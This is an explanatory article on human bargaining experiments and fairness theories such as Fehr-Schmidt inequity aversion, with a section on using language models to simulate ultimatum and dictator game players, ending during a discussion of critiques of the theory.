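# Fairness and risk-taking in human bargaining, and whether language models reproduce them

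## Bargaining games and what pure self-interest predicts

People bargain when each could gain from a deal but they have to agree on its terms. Economists have modelled bargaining mathematically since at least the 1930s, and by the early 1960s researchers were running experiments in which people bargained for real money. More recently, researchers have given the same tasks to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to see whether they bargain as people do.

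Someone who offers a stranger half of a sum may care about fairness, fear a refusal, or have misjudged what the stranger would accept, and the offer looks the same in all three cases. To distinguish between these explanations, economists start with a benchmark of what a person would do if they cared only about their own money.

### A sale in numbers

Suppose Ana is selling a used bicycle and Ben wants to buy it. A shop will give Ana $120 for it, so she won't accept less from Ben. Ben has found an equally good bicycle elsewhere for $200, so he won't pay Ana more than that. These figures are their reservation prices, the worst prices they would accept. The prices from $120 to $200 form the bargaining range, also called the zone of possible agreement.

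If they settle on $150, Ana is $30 better off than she would be with the shop, and Ben is $50 better off than he would be with the other bicycle. These gains are their shares of the $80 surplus. At $180, Ana gains $60 and Ben $20, and the total is still $80. The price only determines how they split the surplus, and they lose all of it if they fail to agree.

A party's reservation price depends on its alternatives. The legal scholar Russell Korobkin, whose account Folberg, Golann and colleagues (2010) reprint in *Preparation, BATNAs & Power, Goal-Setting*, gives the example of a man buying a catering business. If he could get an identical business for $190,000, that is his reservation price. If he thinks the first business is worth a $10,000 premium, his reservation price is $200,000. If he searches harder and finds a similar company for $175,000, his reservation price falls to $175,000, and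 the bargaining range shifts in his favour before he talks to the seller.

Rowe points out in *More Terms in Negotiation* that the range can also be negative, in which case there is no settlement unless somebody's reservation price changes. If the shop had offered Ana $210, she and Ben would have had nothing to bargain about. A failed negotiation therefore does not by itself show that anyone was stubborn or unfair.

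### Three games

Real haggling is hard to interpret because Ana doesn't know Ben's reservation price and he doesn't know hers. In the standard laboratory games, the experimenter avoids this problem by providing the surplus as a sum of money and telling both players how large it is.

In the ultimatum game, one player, the proposer, suggests how to split a sum of money. If the other player, the responder, accepts, both get the proposed amounts. If the responder rejects the offer, both get nothing. Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze (1982) reported the first experiment with the game in *An experimental analysis of ultimatum bargaining*. In *More than Thirty Years of Ultimatum Bargaining Experiments*, Güth and Kocher (2013) attribute part of the game's appeal to its single take-it-or-leave-it offer, which leaves far less room for personal impressions to affect the result. In many earlier experiments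 people bargained face to face, so attraction, prior acquaintance or an honest-looking face could influence the outcome.

The dictator game removes the responder's veto, so one player alone decides how to split the sum. Kirchsteiger (1994), in *The role of envy in ultimatum games*, notes that one can read a dictator's gift as reflecting her true concern for a fair distribution, because she has no refusal to fear. If proposers in the ultimatum game give $4 and dictators give $2, fear of refusal is a plausible explanation for the difference.

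In alternating-offers bargaining, players can negotiate over several rounds. One player proposes a split, and the other accepts it or makes a counter-offer, which the first player can accept or counter in turn. Delay leaves the players worse off, usually because the sum shrinks each round. If there is a fixed last round, that round is an ultimatum game.

### Solving the $10 game

Game theorists solve games like these by backward induction, which means working out the last decision first, then the one before it. One example is an ultimatum game over $10, with offers in whole dollars.

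The responder decides last. If she is offered $1, she can have $1 or nothing, so she accepts. She accepts any larger offer for the same reason. If she is offered $0, she gets nothing either way and is indifferent.

The proposer can work this out too, so he has no reason to offer more than $1. He offers $1 and keeps $9, or he offers nothing and keeps $10 if he expects an indifferent responder to say yes. If offers can be made in cents, the smallest positive offer falls to one cent. If money were perfectly divisible, the only solution would be an offer of zero, which the responder would accept.

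A good deal has to hold for this to go through:

- Each player cares only about their own money and prefers more of it to less. Güth and Kocher call this "material opportunism".
- The responder decides when the offer is in front of her, and cannot bind herself in advance to refuse.
- The proposer knows both of these things and is sure of them.
- The players meet once, so neither gains by building a reputation for toughness.

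The second assumption rules out more outcomes than it seems to. Suppose the responder will reject any offer below $4 and the proposer believes this. His best reply is to offer exactly $4, and given that offer, she loses nothing by having the threshold. Neither can do better by changing plans alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium. The same argument works for any other threshold, so every division of the $10 can occur in a Nash equilibrium. Backward induction rules out nearly all of these equilibria because they rely on a threat the responder would have no reason to carry out. If she were offered $1, rejecting it would cost her a dollar. Game theorists call the remaining equilibria subgame perfect, meaning that each player's plan is still the best one at every point the game could reach, including points it never does reach.

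People depart from the prediction in both roles, but Güth and Kocher consider responders' refusals the bigger problem for the self-interest assumption. A proposer who offers half may be purely selfish and expect low offers to be rejected. But a responder who understands the game and still turns down $2 gives up that money without gaining any in return.

With more rounds, pure self-interest can produce generous offers. Suppose two players divide $10, and if the responder rejects the first offer, the sum shrinks to $4 and she makes the final proposal. She would then take the entire $4 (ignoring the smallest coin), so the first proposer has to offer her $4 at the start and keeps $6. If the sum shrinks only to $9, he has to offer $9. In Kirchsteiger's notation, the offer equals the sum multiplied by the responder's discount factor, which is the fraction of its value that money keeps for her after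 a one-round delay. The proposer's discount factor doesn't affect the result. Experimenters can't control how impatient their subjects are, so they have them divide chips that convert into less cash after a delay.

Bargaining can also have no last round. The economist Ariel Rubinstein solved that version in 1982. Suppose the players are equally patient, with a common discount factor *d*, and the first proposer's share is *x*. A responder who refuses becomes the proposer and can expect *x* one round later, which is worth *dx* now, so the first proposer must offer her *dx*. Then *x* = 1 − *dx*, which gives *x* = 1/(1 + *d*). When *d* is 0.9, two entirely selfish players agree at once on a nearly equal split of about 53 to 47.

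### Doubt and risk aversion

The easiest assumption to drop is that the proposer knows how the responder will react. Suppose a selfish proposer thinks that an offer of $3 has a 50% chance of being accepted, $4 an 85% chance, and $5 a 100% chance (these numbers are invented). Offering $3 earns him $3.50 on average, $4 earns him $5.10, and $5 earns him $5.00. He therefore offers $4, even though he doesn't care about fairness.

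Risk aversion means preferring a certain amount to a gamble with the same average payoff. The usual model is a concave utility function, which assigns a value to each amount of money, with each extra dollar adding less value than the one before. For example, if utility is the square root of the amount, a coin flip for $100 or nothing has an average utility of 5 (half of √100 plus half of √0). A sure $25 has the same utility, so $25 is the gamble's certainty equivalent. A person with this utility function would take a sure $30 over the coin flip, even though the flip pays $50 on average. A risk-neutral person, whose utility function is a straight line, would take the flip over any sure amount below $50.

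If the proposer in the ultimatum game has the same function, he raises his offer from $4 to an even split. An 85% chance of keeping $6 is now worth only about as much to him as a certain $4.30, so he prefers the safe $5. An observer who saw only the offer might well call him fair.

Risk aversion also changes reservation prices when the alternative to a deal is uncertain. Korobkin's other example is a plaintiff with a 75% chance of winning $100,000 at trial. His expected award is $75,000, but he might settle for $50,000 because a trial brings legal fees and strain as well as the risk of winning nothing. With square-root utility, the risk alone would lower his reservation price to $56,250.

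I would be a mistake to lean on this curve too heavily for small sums, though.

If a person's utility over total wealth curved enough to make them refuse modest bets at good odds, they would also refuse large bets on absurdly good terms. So caution over $10 probably has another source, such as a particular dislike of losses.

### Putting a language model in the game

Türkoğlu (2026), in *Large Language Models*, defines a large language model as a neural network that has learned from a large amount of writing to produce text, by repeatedly predicting how a passage continues. It works in tokens, which are words or parts of words. After this first training, a model continues a question instead of answering it. Post-training turns it into an assistant. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes three common stages: the model imitates example answers, then learns from people's choices between pairs of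 its own answers, then earns rewards on tasks where a program can check the result.

To have a language model play a game, a researcher writes the rules and the model's role into a prompt and reads the offer or decision from the reply. The researcher repeats the prompt many times because the software draws each token at random from the model's probabilities, so replies can vary. The plan for *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), a study of coordination games, called for 50 responses per model to each question. It also varied whether the prompt described the other player as another language model, a person or a copy of the model itself.

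A setting called temperature controls how randomly a model chooses tokens. Barolo (2026) explains in *From Tokens To Agents* that a low temperature favours the most likely tokens, a temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and a higher one makes them more even. If a model gives "5" a probability of 90% and "4" the other 10%, a temperature of 2 changes those to 75% and 25%. But if the probability of "5" starts at 99.9999%, the same temperature lowers it only to 99.9%.

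### Three meanings of "reproducing human behaviour"

A researcher who says that a model's offers match people's might mean at least three things. The average offer could be the same. The spread could be the same, with as many generous and stingy offers as in a group of people. Or the model could respond as people do when the stakes, the player's role or the opponent changes. A model can match people's average offer but not their spread or their responses to change, as in this made-up case with $10 to divide.

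| | 100 people | One model, 100 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum offers | 40 offer $5, 40 offer $4, 20 offer $2 | All offer $4 |
| Average ultimatum offer | $4 | $4 |
| Average dictator gift | $2 | $4 |

In the ultimatum game, the model and the human proposers both offer $4 on average. But if responders refuse anything below $3, 20 of the 100 human proposers end up with no deal, while the model always gets one. When the responder can't refuse, people give half as much, but the model still gives $4. So the model isn't offering $4 because the responder could refuse, and the ultimatum game alone could not have shown this.

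Real studies show gaps of this kind. For *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025) turned the instructions from nine published experiments on business decisions into prompts and collected as many simulated answers as there had been human ones. The models mostly reproduced the effects, often in both direction and statistical significance. For example, like people, they set a higher minimum price in an auction when there were more bidders. Matching an effect's direction is easier than matching its size, however, and there were sizable gaps between the distributions of simulated and human answers. These were measured by the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far the answers must be moved, on average, to turn one set into the other (80 cents for the ultimatum offers in the table above). The study used older models, including GPT-4 and its contemporaries,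 and left out models trained to reason at length before answering.

Studies often find that language models' answers vary less than people's. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) reviewed 21 simulation studies. Nine had assessed the variance of the answers, and only two of those found it comparable to the human level. Neither invented personal profiles nor higher temperatures reliably fixed the problem. *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (2026), a study of how people and models interpret words such as "only" and "even", found that one model's answers hardly changed as the temperature rose from 0 to 2.

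That study also raises the more basic objection that human offers vary because people differ, whereas samples from one model vary because of noise around a single judgement. So even if a model's 100 offers had exactly the human spread, they would not represent 100 different bargainers. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) divides the field into work that finds models human-like in aggregate and work that finds them more deterministic as they become more capable. Both findings can be true of the same model if one study measures its average and the other its spread, which may explain some of the disagreement.

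## What people offer and what they refuse

In their 1982 experiment, Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze had 21 pairs of players divide sums of 4 to 10 German marks. Backward induction predicts that proposers will offer next to nothing. *Bargaining experiments*, a set of lecture notes by Falk, reports that seven of the 21 proposers offered exactly half and that the average offer was 37%. A week later, when the players had some experience of the game, only two offered half and the average fell to 32%. Responders refused five of the 21 offers made that second time. *Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen, 2003) mentions one refusal in which a responder gave up 1.20 marks so that the proposer would not keep 2.80.

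The 1982 article also contained a second game. One player sorted five black chips and nine white ones into two piles, and the other chose a pile. Every chip was worth 2 to the first player. To the second, a black chip was worth 2 and a white one only 1. A selfish first player separates the colours, expecting the second to take the black pile, which leaves them with 18 and 10. By taking the white pile instead, the second player could make the first lose 8 while giving up only 1 herself. Van Damme, Binmore and colleagues (2014) point out in *How Werner Güth's ultimatum game shaped our understanding of social behavior* that the selfish prediction nevertheless did much better here than in the ultimatum game. They suggest that anyone can see at once that a lopsided split of money is unfair, whereas the chip game takes some calculation.

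### The usual range

Oosterbeek and colleagues pooled 75 results from 37 papers and 25 countries, leaving out experiments with imaginary money. Proposers offered 40% of the sum on average, and responders refused 16% of offers. The median sum was $10. More than a third of the results came from the United States, and in nearly two thirds the players were mainly economics or business students.

That analysis uses one average per experiment because few papers reported how widely offers varied. Falk's tally of nine samples provides some of this missing information. Of 875 offers, 71% were between 40% and 50% of the sum, and fewer than 4% were below 20%.

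Güth and Kocher report that responders accept nearly all offers of 40% to 50%, and that the acceptance rate quickly approaches zero below 20%. A few people also refuse offers of more than half. Given these refusals, proposers earn the most by offering an even split or around 40%. So a proposer who cared only about money and knew the responders well would offer about what the average person offers.

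Offers and refusals both depend on how researchers collect the answers. Most researchers show the responder an actual offer. Others use the strategy method, in which the responder states the lowest offer she would accept before she knows the actual one. Refusal rates are about 13 percentage points higher with the strategy method, and offers are higher too, so the two measurements are not interchangeable. One explanation, from Güth and Reinhard Tietz, is that the strategy method makes people think harder about fairness.

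Offers also depend on how the proposer got the role. In most experiments the money is a windfall and chance assigns the roles. When Güth and Tietz auctioned the roles, people paid about twice as much to be proposer as to be responder. Equal splits almost disappeared, and responders got about a third of the money. Elizabeth Hoffman and colleagues gave the proposer's role to people with better quiz scores, which also reduced equal sharing. Güth and Kocher conclude that the windfall explains why half is the most common offer, but not why people make sizeable offers.

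### When the responder can answer with an offer

In a two-round bargaining game between purely self-interested players, the first offer should equal the fraction of the sum that remains after a refusal. Ken Binmore, Avner Shaked and John Sutton tested this in 1985 with 100 pence that would shrink to 25. The most common first offer was 50 pence. The researchers then told the responders that they would make the first offer in a second game, where the most common offer was 25 pence, as the theory predicts. But the researchers had also told players, in capital letters in the instructions, that they would be doing the experimenters a favour by maximising their winnings. The test is also weak because a predicted offer of 25% is fairly moderate.

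Güth and Tietz ran a stronger test in which the sum shrank after a refusal, either to a tenth or to nine tenths of its original size. The theory predicts offers of 10% in the first case and 90% in the second. In the first case, proposers offered 24% on average, and 33% after the players had swapped roles, so experience moved them away from the prediction. In the second case, the average offer stayed below half, and responders refused 62% of offers, according to Kirchsteiger. Generosity can't be the whole explanation, since proposers in the second case offered far less than the theory predicted.

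Some of the error probably comes from failing to look ahead. Güth and Kocher describe a 2002 experiment by Eric Johnson and colleagues that recorded which figures players opened on their screens. Players made early offers without looking up how much money would be available in later rounds, which they needed to know for backward induction.

Jack Ochs and Alvin Roth watched 760 bargains, in which responders refused 16% of first offers. After 81% of those refusals, the responder proposed a split that gave her less than she had just turned down. She might refuse $8 out of $30 and then, with only $12 left to split, ask for $6. Falk lists three other studies in which the figure was between 65% and 88%. These counteroffers are harder to dismiss as mistakes than a refusal alone, because the players chose the smaller amount and wrote it down. Ochs and Roth concluded that the players cared about something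 besides money.

### Taking away the veto

*Fairness in simple bargaining experiments* (Forsythe, Horowitz and colleagues, 1994) reports ultimatum and dictator games played both with and without real money. In the dictator game, the other player cannot reject the offer. If people gave only because they wanted to be fair, offers would be distributed the same way in both games. With real money, the distributions clearly differed, and they still did when the sum was doubled. By Falk's figures, 82% of paid ultimatum offers were between 40% and 50% of the sum, while paid dictators most often gave nothing, though a cluster of them gave about half.

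When the money was imaginary, removing the veto no longer shifted offers towards zero. This complicates any comparison with a language model, which isn't playing for real money either.

Christoph Engel's 2011 meta-analysis of dictator experiments put the average gift at about 28%, compared with an average offer of 40% in ultimatum games. The 12-point gap shows that some people offer more when the other side can refuse, but it doesn't measure how much fear of refusal changes each person's offer. Suppose one person gives nothing as a dictator and 40% as a proposer, while another gives 50% in both games. Their average rises by 20 points, from 25% to 45%, although fear of refusal raised the first person's offer by 40 points and the second person's not at all. Nor does the gap show how much of a kind proposer's offer also made sense as a way to avoid refusal.

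In a 1995 experiment that Falk describes, Gary Bolton and Rami Zwick used an "impunity game", in which a responder who refuses an offer loses only her own share and the proposer keeps his. Since a refusal cost proposers nothing, they had no financial reason to offer more to avoid one, and in the last five rounds every proposer made the selfish offer.

Dictators may give part of their 28% because the experimenter can see their choices, rather than out of generosity. When Hoffman and colleagues kept even the experimenter from seeing who gave what, about 70% of dictators gave nothing, and almost nobody gave more than 30%. Falk asks whether such elaborate secrecy might itself affect people, perhaps by leading them to think the experimenter expects them to be selfish. Bolton and Zwick found that the same measures had little effect on ultimatum offers.

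A second doubt concerns the options dictators are given. In the usual dictator game, the least generous choice is to give nothing. When John List (2007) also let dictators take money from the other player, far fewer of them gave anything. Engel's meta-analysis had found no significant effect of allowing people to take. According to FORRT's *Dictator games*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, Le Zhang and Andreas Ortmann reran the meta-analysis in 2014 and found it robust except on this point. In their analysis, the option to take has a large and statistically significant effect.

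Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang (2007) had dictators choose between two amounts for themselves and let them find out, for free, what each choice would give the other player. Many didn't look and took the larger amount. When the consequences were shown from the start, most dictators chose the fairer option. So some of the people who share in the standard game are probably trying not to feel or look selfish, and they stop sharing when they have an excuse.

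These findings lower the estimate of how much people give unprompted, and a gift in a dictator game is poor evidence of what someone would do outside it. If anything, they strengthen the case that proposers fear refusal, because the less people give freely, the more of an ultimatum offer needs another explanation. They don't affect the evidence on responders' refusals. Camerer and Thaler (1995) had already noted in *Anomalies* that ultimatum results hold up well when the stakes or the players' nationality change, while dictator results are sensitive to many details of the design.

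### Larger sums

Raising the sum at stake has little effect on the share people offer, which gives limited support to the idea that people insist on fairness only when it costs them little, as when they turn down $2. Across the experiments that Oosterbeek and colleagues pooled, the offered share falls by less than 6 percentage points from the smallest sum to the largest, measured relative to national income per person. Hoffman and colleagues raised the sum from $10 to $100 in the United States and found no clear change in offers. Some responders turned down as much as $30.

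The size of the sum affects refusals more than it affects offers. In the pooled results, responders refuse a given share less often when the sum is larger, though the share matters much more to them. Raising the sum by 48% cuts refusals about as much as raising the offer by one percentage point. For a responder offered 40% of $10, the first change adds $1.92 and the second adds 10 cents.

Lisa Cameron ran the game in Indonesia, where a research budget could fund larger stakes relative to income. Her largest sum was about $100, in a country where yearly output per person was $670. Accounts of her findings differ. Falk, citing a 1995 version, reports that refusals did not depend on the stakes and that offers moved towards an even split as the stakes rose. Oosterbeek and colleagues, citing her 1999 article, count it among the studies in which larger stakes reduced refusals but did not change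 offers. Falk's own table fits Oosterbeek and colleagues' account of the offers better, since 66% of offers were between 40% and 50% with the middle sum and 57% with the largest.

Refusals are hard to study at high stakes because most proposers offer nearly half, which leaves few low offers for responders to accept or refuse. In villages in northeast India, Steffen Andersen and colleagues (2011) encouraged proposers to make low offers and used sums as large as many months' wages. Responders accepted nearly every offer when the sums were largest. So most people will accept an unfair split if the sum is large enough, but ordinary experiments use sums too small to reach that point.

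### Four cities and fifteen small societies

Roth and colleagues (1991) ran the ultimatum game in Pittsburgh, Ljubljana, Tokyo and Jerusalem. To make the results comparable, they matched the translations and the purchasing power of the sums, and had people bargain over tokens so that offers wouldn't cluster at round numbers of dollars or yen. In the first round, the most common offer was half in all four cities. By the tenth, it was still half in Pittsburgh and Ljubljana, but 40% to 45% in Tokyo and 40% in Jerusalem.

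Responders' behavior explains the drift in offers. For nearly any offer, responders in Jerusalem were the most likely to accept, followed by those in Tokyo. Proposers seem to have started from the same idea of a fair split and then learned how much less responders in their own city would accept. The researchers also ran a market game, in which several proposers competed to have one responder accept their offer. Offers in that game rose to nearly the whole sum in every city, which makes it unlikely that language or currency caused the differences in the ultimatum game.

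It is unclear whether these differences were cultural. Oosterbeek and colleagues object that nobody knows whether Pittsburgh differs more from Jerusalem than from New York. They also note that Roth's team found higher offers in the United States than in Japan, while Nancy Buchan and colleagues later found the reverse. In the pooled data, offers did not differ significantly between regions of the world, but refusal rates did. Responders in Asia refused more often than Americans, and responders in the eastern United States refused more often than those in the west.

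They then tried seven measures of national character and economy, including individualism, trust and income inequality. Only respect for authority predicted either offers or refusals, and it went with lower offers. Testing seven measures against both outcomes takes fourteen tests, so one positive result is weak evidence. Marini and Ulivieri (2024), in *Meta-analyses in Economic Psychology*, find that a country's individualism predicts behaviour in a set of tasks that includes the dictator game. That need not conflict with the older result, because dictators don't have to guess what a responder will accept.

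Joseph Henrich and colleagues looked much further afield, at fifteen small societies of foragers, herders and farmers. Average offers ran from 26% among the Machiguenga of Peru to 58% among the Lamalera of Indonesia. A few of the groups, with figures from Falk's notes, show how loosely offers and refusals go together:

| Group | Average offer | Offers refused |
|---|---|---|
| Machiguenga (Peru) | 26% | 1 of 21 |
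| Hadza, small camps (Tanzania) | 27% | 8 of 29 |
| Tsimané (Bolivia) | 37% | 0 of 70 |
| Gnau (Papua New Guinea) | 38% | 10 of 25 |
| Orma (Kenya) | 44% | 2 of 56 |

The Machiguenga and the Hadza in small camps made almost the same offers, but the Machiguenga rarely refused them, while the Hadza refused more than a quarter. Although the samples are small, chance is unlikely to explain differences between groups as large as 0 refusals in 70 offers and 10 in 25.

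Henrich (2004) links the variation to how people deal with each other in everyday life. In an earlier report on the project, offers were higher in societies where people relied more on buying and selling. This is a correlation across a handful of groups, so it can't show that markets make people share. But the differences between societies do rule out a 40% offer being simply human nature. Most of the figures in this literature come from students in rich countries, whose habits are one case among many.

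### Whether the proposer had a choice

A responder who refuses an offer might be reacting to the split itself or to the person who proposed it. Experimenters separate the two by keeping the money the same and changing how the offer came about. Van Damme and colleagues report that responders are more likely to accept a split of 9 to 1 if chance produced it or if the rules left the proposer no fairer option. Sally Blount found in 1995 that people were willing to accept less from a random device than from a person who gains from a low offer.

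Armin Falk, Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher (2003) varied the alternatives open to a human proposer. He could always propose keeping 8 and giving the responder 2. His other option was an even split in one version and keeping all 10 in another. Responders refused the 8/2 offer far more often when the alternative was an even split, which made 8/2 the greedy choice, than when it was keeping everything, which made 8/2 the kinder one. If people cared only about the final amounts, they would have refused equally often in both versions. But some responders refused 8/2 even when the proposer had no alternative, so the amounts matter too.

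Refusals also depend on whether responders know how much money is being divided. Two dollars is half of $4 but a tenth of $20, and Camerer and Thaler note that people turn down a small share only when they know it is small. Bohnet and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Social comparisons in ultimatum bargaining*, told some responders how large the sum was and others what the average offer had been. Either piece of information raised both offers and refusals, and by similar amounts. A responder who knows the average offer can compare her own with what others in her position are getting, though she learns nothing new about the gap between her and her proposer. She may refuse an offer that is below the average.

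## Inequity aversion and rival explanations of fairness

A responder who refuses $2 out of $10 would rather both players get nothing than get $2 herself while the proposer gets $8. Economists can treat this preference as rational if they let her utility depend on the proposer's money as well as her own. *A Theory of Fairness, Competition and Cooperation* (Fehr and Schmidt, 1999) presents the best-known model of this kind. It assumes that some people are selfish and others are inequity averse, meaning they will give up money to reduce the difference between their own payoff and someone else's.

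If a player receives *x* and the other player receives *y*, her utility is:

*U* = *x* − α × max(*y* − *x*, 0) − β × max(*x* − *y*, 0)

If she has less than the other player, she subtracts alpha times the shortfall. If she has more, she subtracts beta times the excess. With an alpha of 0.5, the $2 offer has a utility of 2 − 0.5 × 6 = −1. Refusing it has a utility of 0, so she refuses.

Someone who is ahead and has a beta of 0.5 doesn't care whether she keeps a dollar or gives it to the other player. With a beta of 1 she would be willing to burn a dollar to reduce her lead, which Fehr and Schmidt consider implausible, so they keep beta below 1. They set no upper limit on alpha. Someone who is behind will give up a dollar if doing so costs the other player more than (1 + α)/α dollars, which is $3 for an alpha of 0.5, $2 for an alpha of 1 and $1.25 for an alpha of 4. Fehr and Schmidt also assume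 that beta is never negative and never larger than alpha, so nobody enjoys being ahead or minds it more than being behind.

### Deriving refusals and gifts

Let *s* be the share of the sum that the proposer offers. If *s* is below half, the responder's shortfall is (1 − *s*) − *s*, or 1 − 2*s*, so accepting gives her a utility of *s* − α(1 − 2*s*). She accepts if this is at least zero. Collecting the terms in *s* gives *s*(1 + 2α) ≥ α, so her acceptance threshold is:

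*s* = α / (1 + 2α)

For an alpha of 0.5, the threshold is 0.5/2, or 25% of the sum. For an alpha of 1 it is 1/3, and for an alpha of 4 it is 4/9, or about 44%. The threshold approaches half as alpha grows but never reaches it, because she isn't behind in an even split. She also accepts anything above half, since with a beta below 1 the money always outweighs her discomfort at being ahead. The few people who refuse such offers in experiments don't fit the model.

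A dictator who gives away a share *s* of up to half has a utility of (1 − *s*) − β(1 − 2*s*), which equals (1 − β) + (2β − 1)*s*. If β is above one half, his utility rises with every cent he gives until the split is even. Giving more would cost him money and also put him behind. If β is below one half, every cent he gives lowers his utility, so he gives nothing.

Real dictators are less extreme. By Fehr and Schmidt's figures, about 60% of the dictators in the experiment by Forsythe and colleagues gave more than nothing but less than half, as did about 20% in a study by James Andreoni and John Miller. Fehr and Schmidt point out that the model can produce such gifts if each extra dollar of advantage bothers the dictator more than the last. They kept the straight-line version because it is simpler.

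In the ultimatum game, a proposer with a beta above one half offers half, whether or not he fears a refusal. A proposer with a lower beta would like to keep more, and is limited only by the smallest offer the responder will accept. If he knows her alpha, he offers exactly that amount. Otherwise he has to weigh a larger share for himself against a greater risk of refusal.

### The numbers Fehr and Schmidt chose

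Fehr and Schmidt proposed a distribution of alpha and beta that roughly matched the results of ultimatum experiments:

| Parameter | Value | Share of people | Behaviour in the ultimatum game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | 0 | 30% | Accepts any positive offer |
| Alpha | 0.5 | 30% | Accepts 25% or more |
| Alpha | 1 | 30% | Accepts 33% or more |
| Alpha | 4 | 10% | Accepts 44% or more |
| Beta | 0 | 30% | Offers 33% |
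| Beta | 0.25 | 30% | Offers 44% |
| Beta | 0.6 | 40% | Offers 50% |

The proposers with a beta of zero are entirely selfish, yet they offer a third of the sum. If such a proposer offers a quarter, 60% of responders accept, and he earns 45% of the sum on average. If he offers a third, 90% accept and he earns 60%. If he offers 4/9, everyone accepts, but he keeps only 56%.

These proposers would offer 43% on average, close to the 40% that Oosterbeek and colleagues found in real experiments. But only the 10% of responders with an alpha of 4 would refuse any of these offers, and they would refuse only offers of a third, which 30% of proposers make. Responders would therefore refuse 3% of offers, compared with 16% in the pooled experiments. Real proposers probably know less about responders than this calculation assumes.

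Fehr and Schmidt wanted the same preferences to explain why people share in some games and not in others. In Roth and colleagues' market game, several proposers competed for one responder. A proposer who dislikes inequality can't prevent it by offering less, because a rival will outbid him and he will get nothing, so he does better by raising his own bid. Fehr and Schmidt prove that the responder gets the whole sum however much the players dislike being behind (alpha) or ahead (beta).

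### Later estimates

The average alpha in Fehr and Schmidt's distribution is 0.85 and the average beta is 0.315. Nunnari and Pozzi's *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates* (2022) pooled 289 estimates from 40 articles and found an average alpha of 0.47 (95% interval 0.30 to 0.64) and an average beta of 0.33 (95% interval 0.27 to 0.40). The pooled beta is close to Fehr and Schmidt's, but the pooled alpha is only slightly more than half of theirs.

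Putting an average alpha into the threshold formula does not give the average threshold. Fehr and Schmidt's average alpha of 0.85 gives a threshold of 31%, while the thresholds in their distribution average 22%. The 10% of people with an alpha of 4 raise the average alpha a lot but can't have a threshold above 50%.

The averages also hide a large difference between kinds of task. In Nunnari and Pozzi's model, alpha is about 0.83 when estimated from games in which both players make choices, but about 0.24 when estimated from tasks in which one person chooses between ways of dividing money. The median of the individual-choice estimates was slightly negative (−0.07). Beta was higher in individual choices than in games, at 0.37 compared with about 0.23. People seem to mind being behind much more when the person ahead of them has had a say in the outcome.

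The analysis gives only weak support to the assumption that people mind being behind more than being ahead. The pooled alpha is larger than the pooled beta, but the difference is not statistically significant, and beta was at least as large as alpha in 83 of the 140 pairs of estimates. Correcting for possible publication bias reverses the order, with alpha at 0.34 and beta at 0.40, although Nunnari and Pozzi found no compelling evidence of such bias, so the correction may be unnecessary.

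### Comparing yourself with the average

Gary Bolton and Axel Ockenfels (2000) also assume that people dislike unequal payoffs, but in their theory a person looks only at her own share of the total. With two players this makes little difference, since anyone who gets less than half is also behind the other player.

With three players, the theories can make different predictions. Suppose Ana and Ben have $40 each and Carl has $70, and Ana can pay $1 to destroy $30 belonging to one of the others. Whichever she picks, she ends up with $39 out of $119, so a person who cares only about her relative share has no reason to prefer either target. In the Fehr-Schmidt model, she compares herself with each person separately, so if she pays at all, she picks Carl. Destroying his money leaves all three almost level, while destroying Ben's leaves her $31 behind Carl and $29 ahead of Ben.

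Experimenters have created similar situations in public-good games. Each player decides how much money to put into a common pot, which benefits everyone equally, but a contributor gets back only part of her own contribution. In one version, players can then pay to reduce each other's earnings. When Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter ran this version, the vast majority of punishments were by contributors against players who had contributed less. Fehr and Schmidt argue that people who cared only about their relative share would have been just as willing to punish another contributor.

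Dictator games provide evidence against both theories. Bolton and Ockenfels assume that a tiny departure from equality causes almost no discomfort, so a dictator who wants money should always keep a little more than half. Yet 20% of dictators in one of the experiments above and 40% in the other gave exactly half. The Fehr-Schmidt model allows for equal splits, but its linear form can't account for dictators who gave something less than half.

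### Caring about the total and the worst-off

Charness and Rabin (2001) tested these theories with a range of simple games. They found that people cared more about raising everyone's payoffs, especially the lowest ones, than about reducing differences between them.

Suppose Ana can choose $5 for herself and $5 for Ben, or $5 for herself and $8 for Ben. If her alpha is positive, she chooses the even split, because Ben's extra $3 would put her behind. If she cares about the total, she chooses the $8 for Ben. Helping Ben has to put him ahead for the choice to distinguish the two theories. If Ana were richer, a gift to Ben would both help the worse-off person and narrow the gap, so either theory could explain it.

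In the Fehr-Schmidt formula, a person who is glad of Ben's extra $3 has a negative alpha. Since the median alpha from individual choices was slightly below zero, such people may be common, at least when nobody has provoked them. But a concern for the total cannot explain why responders refuse low offers, because a refusal destroys the whole sum and leaves the worse-off player, usually the responder, with even less. Charness and Rabin therefore also include reciprocity in their explanation. Their subjects stopped making sacrifices for people who were unwilling to make any themselves, and sometimes punished unfair behaviour.

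### Returning kindness and harm

Matthew Rabin built a theory around reciprocity in 1993. In his model, people want to help those who mean to treat them well and hurt those who mean to treat them badly. They judge what someone meant partly by what else that person could have done.

Responders refused an 8/2 split more often when the proposer could have offered half. Reciprocity can explain this difference, but inequity aversion with a fixed alpha can't, because the responder would ignore the alternative. However, reciprocity can't explain why some people refuse an 8/2 split that the proposer had no power to change, or why a dictator would share with a stranger who has done nothing for him.

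Rabin's model also has a problem with games in which players take turns. In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. Fehr and Schmidt note that when one player moves first, Rabin's model allows the second to cooperate even after the first has defected. In experiments, second players almost never do this, though they often cooperate after the first player has cooperated. Later models of reciprocity, including one by Armin Falk and Urs Fischbacher, avoid this problem.

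None of the four theories explains all the evidence. Inequity aversion is the best at explaining both refusals and market outcomes with one short formula, which probably accounts for much of its popularity.

### The dispute over the fit

Ken Binmore and Avner Shaked, two of the economists behind the 1985 experiment with the shrinking 100 pence, thought this popularity was undeserved. In *Experimental economics*, Binmore and Shaked (2010) argued that experimental economists should tighten their standards, using inequity aversion as a case study. They criticized Fehr and Schmidt's attempt to show that the distribution in the table, which was taken from ultimatum games, also fitted the results of other games. Shaked had set out the technical case earlier.

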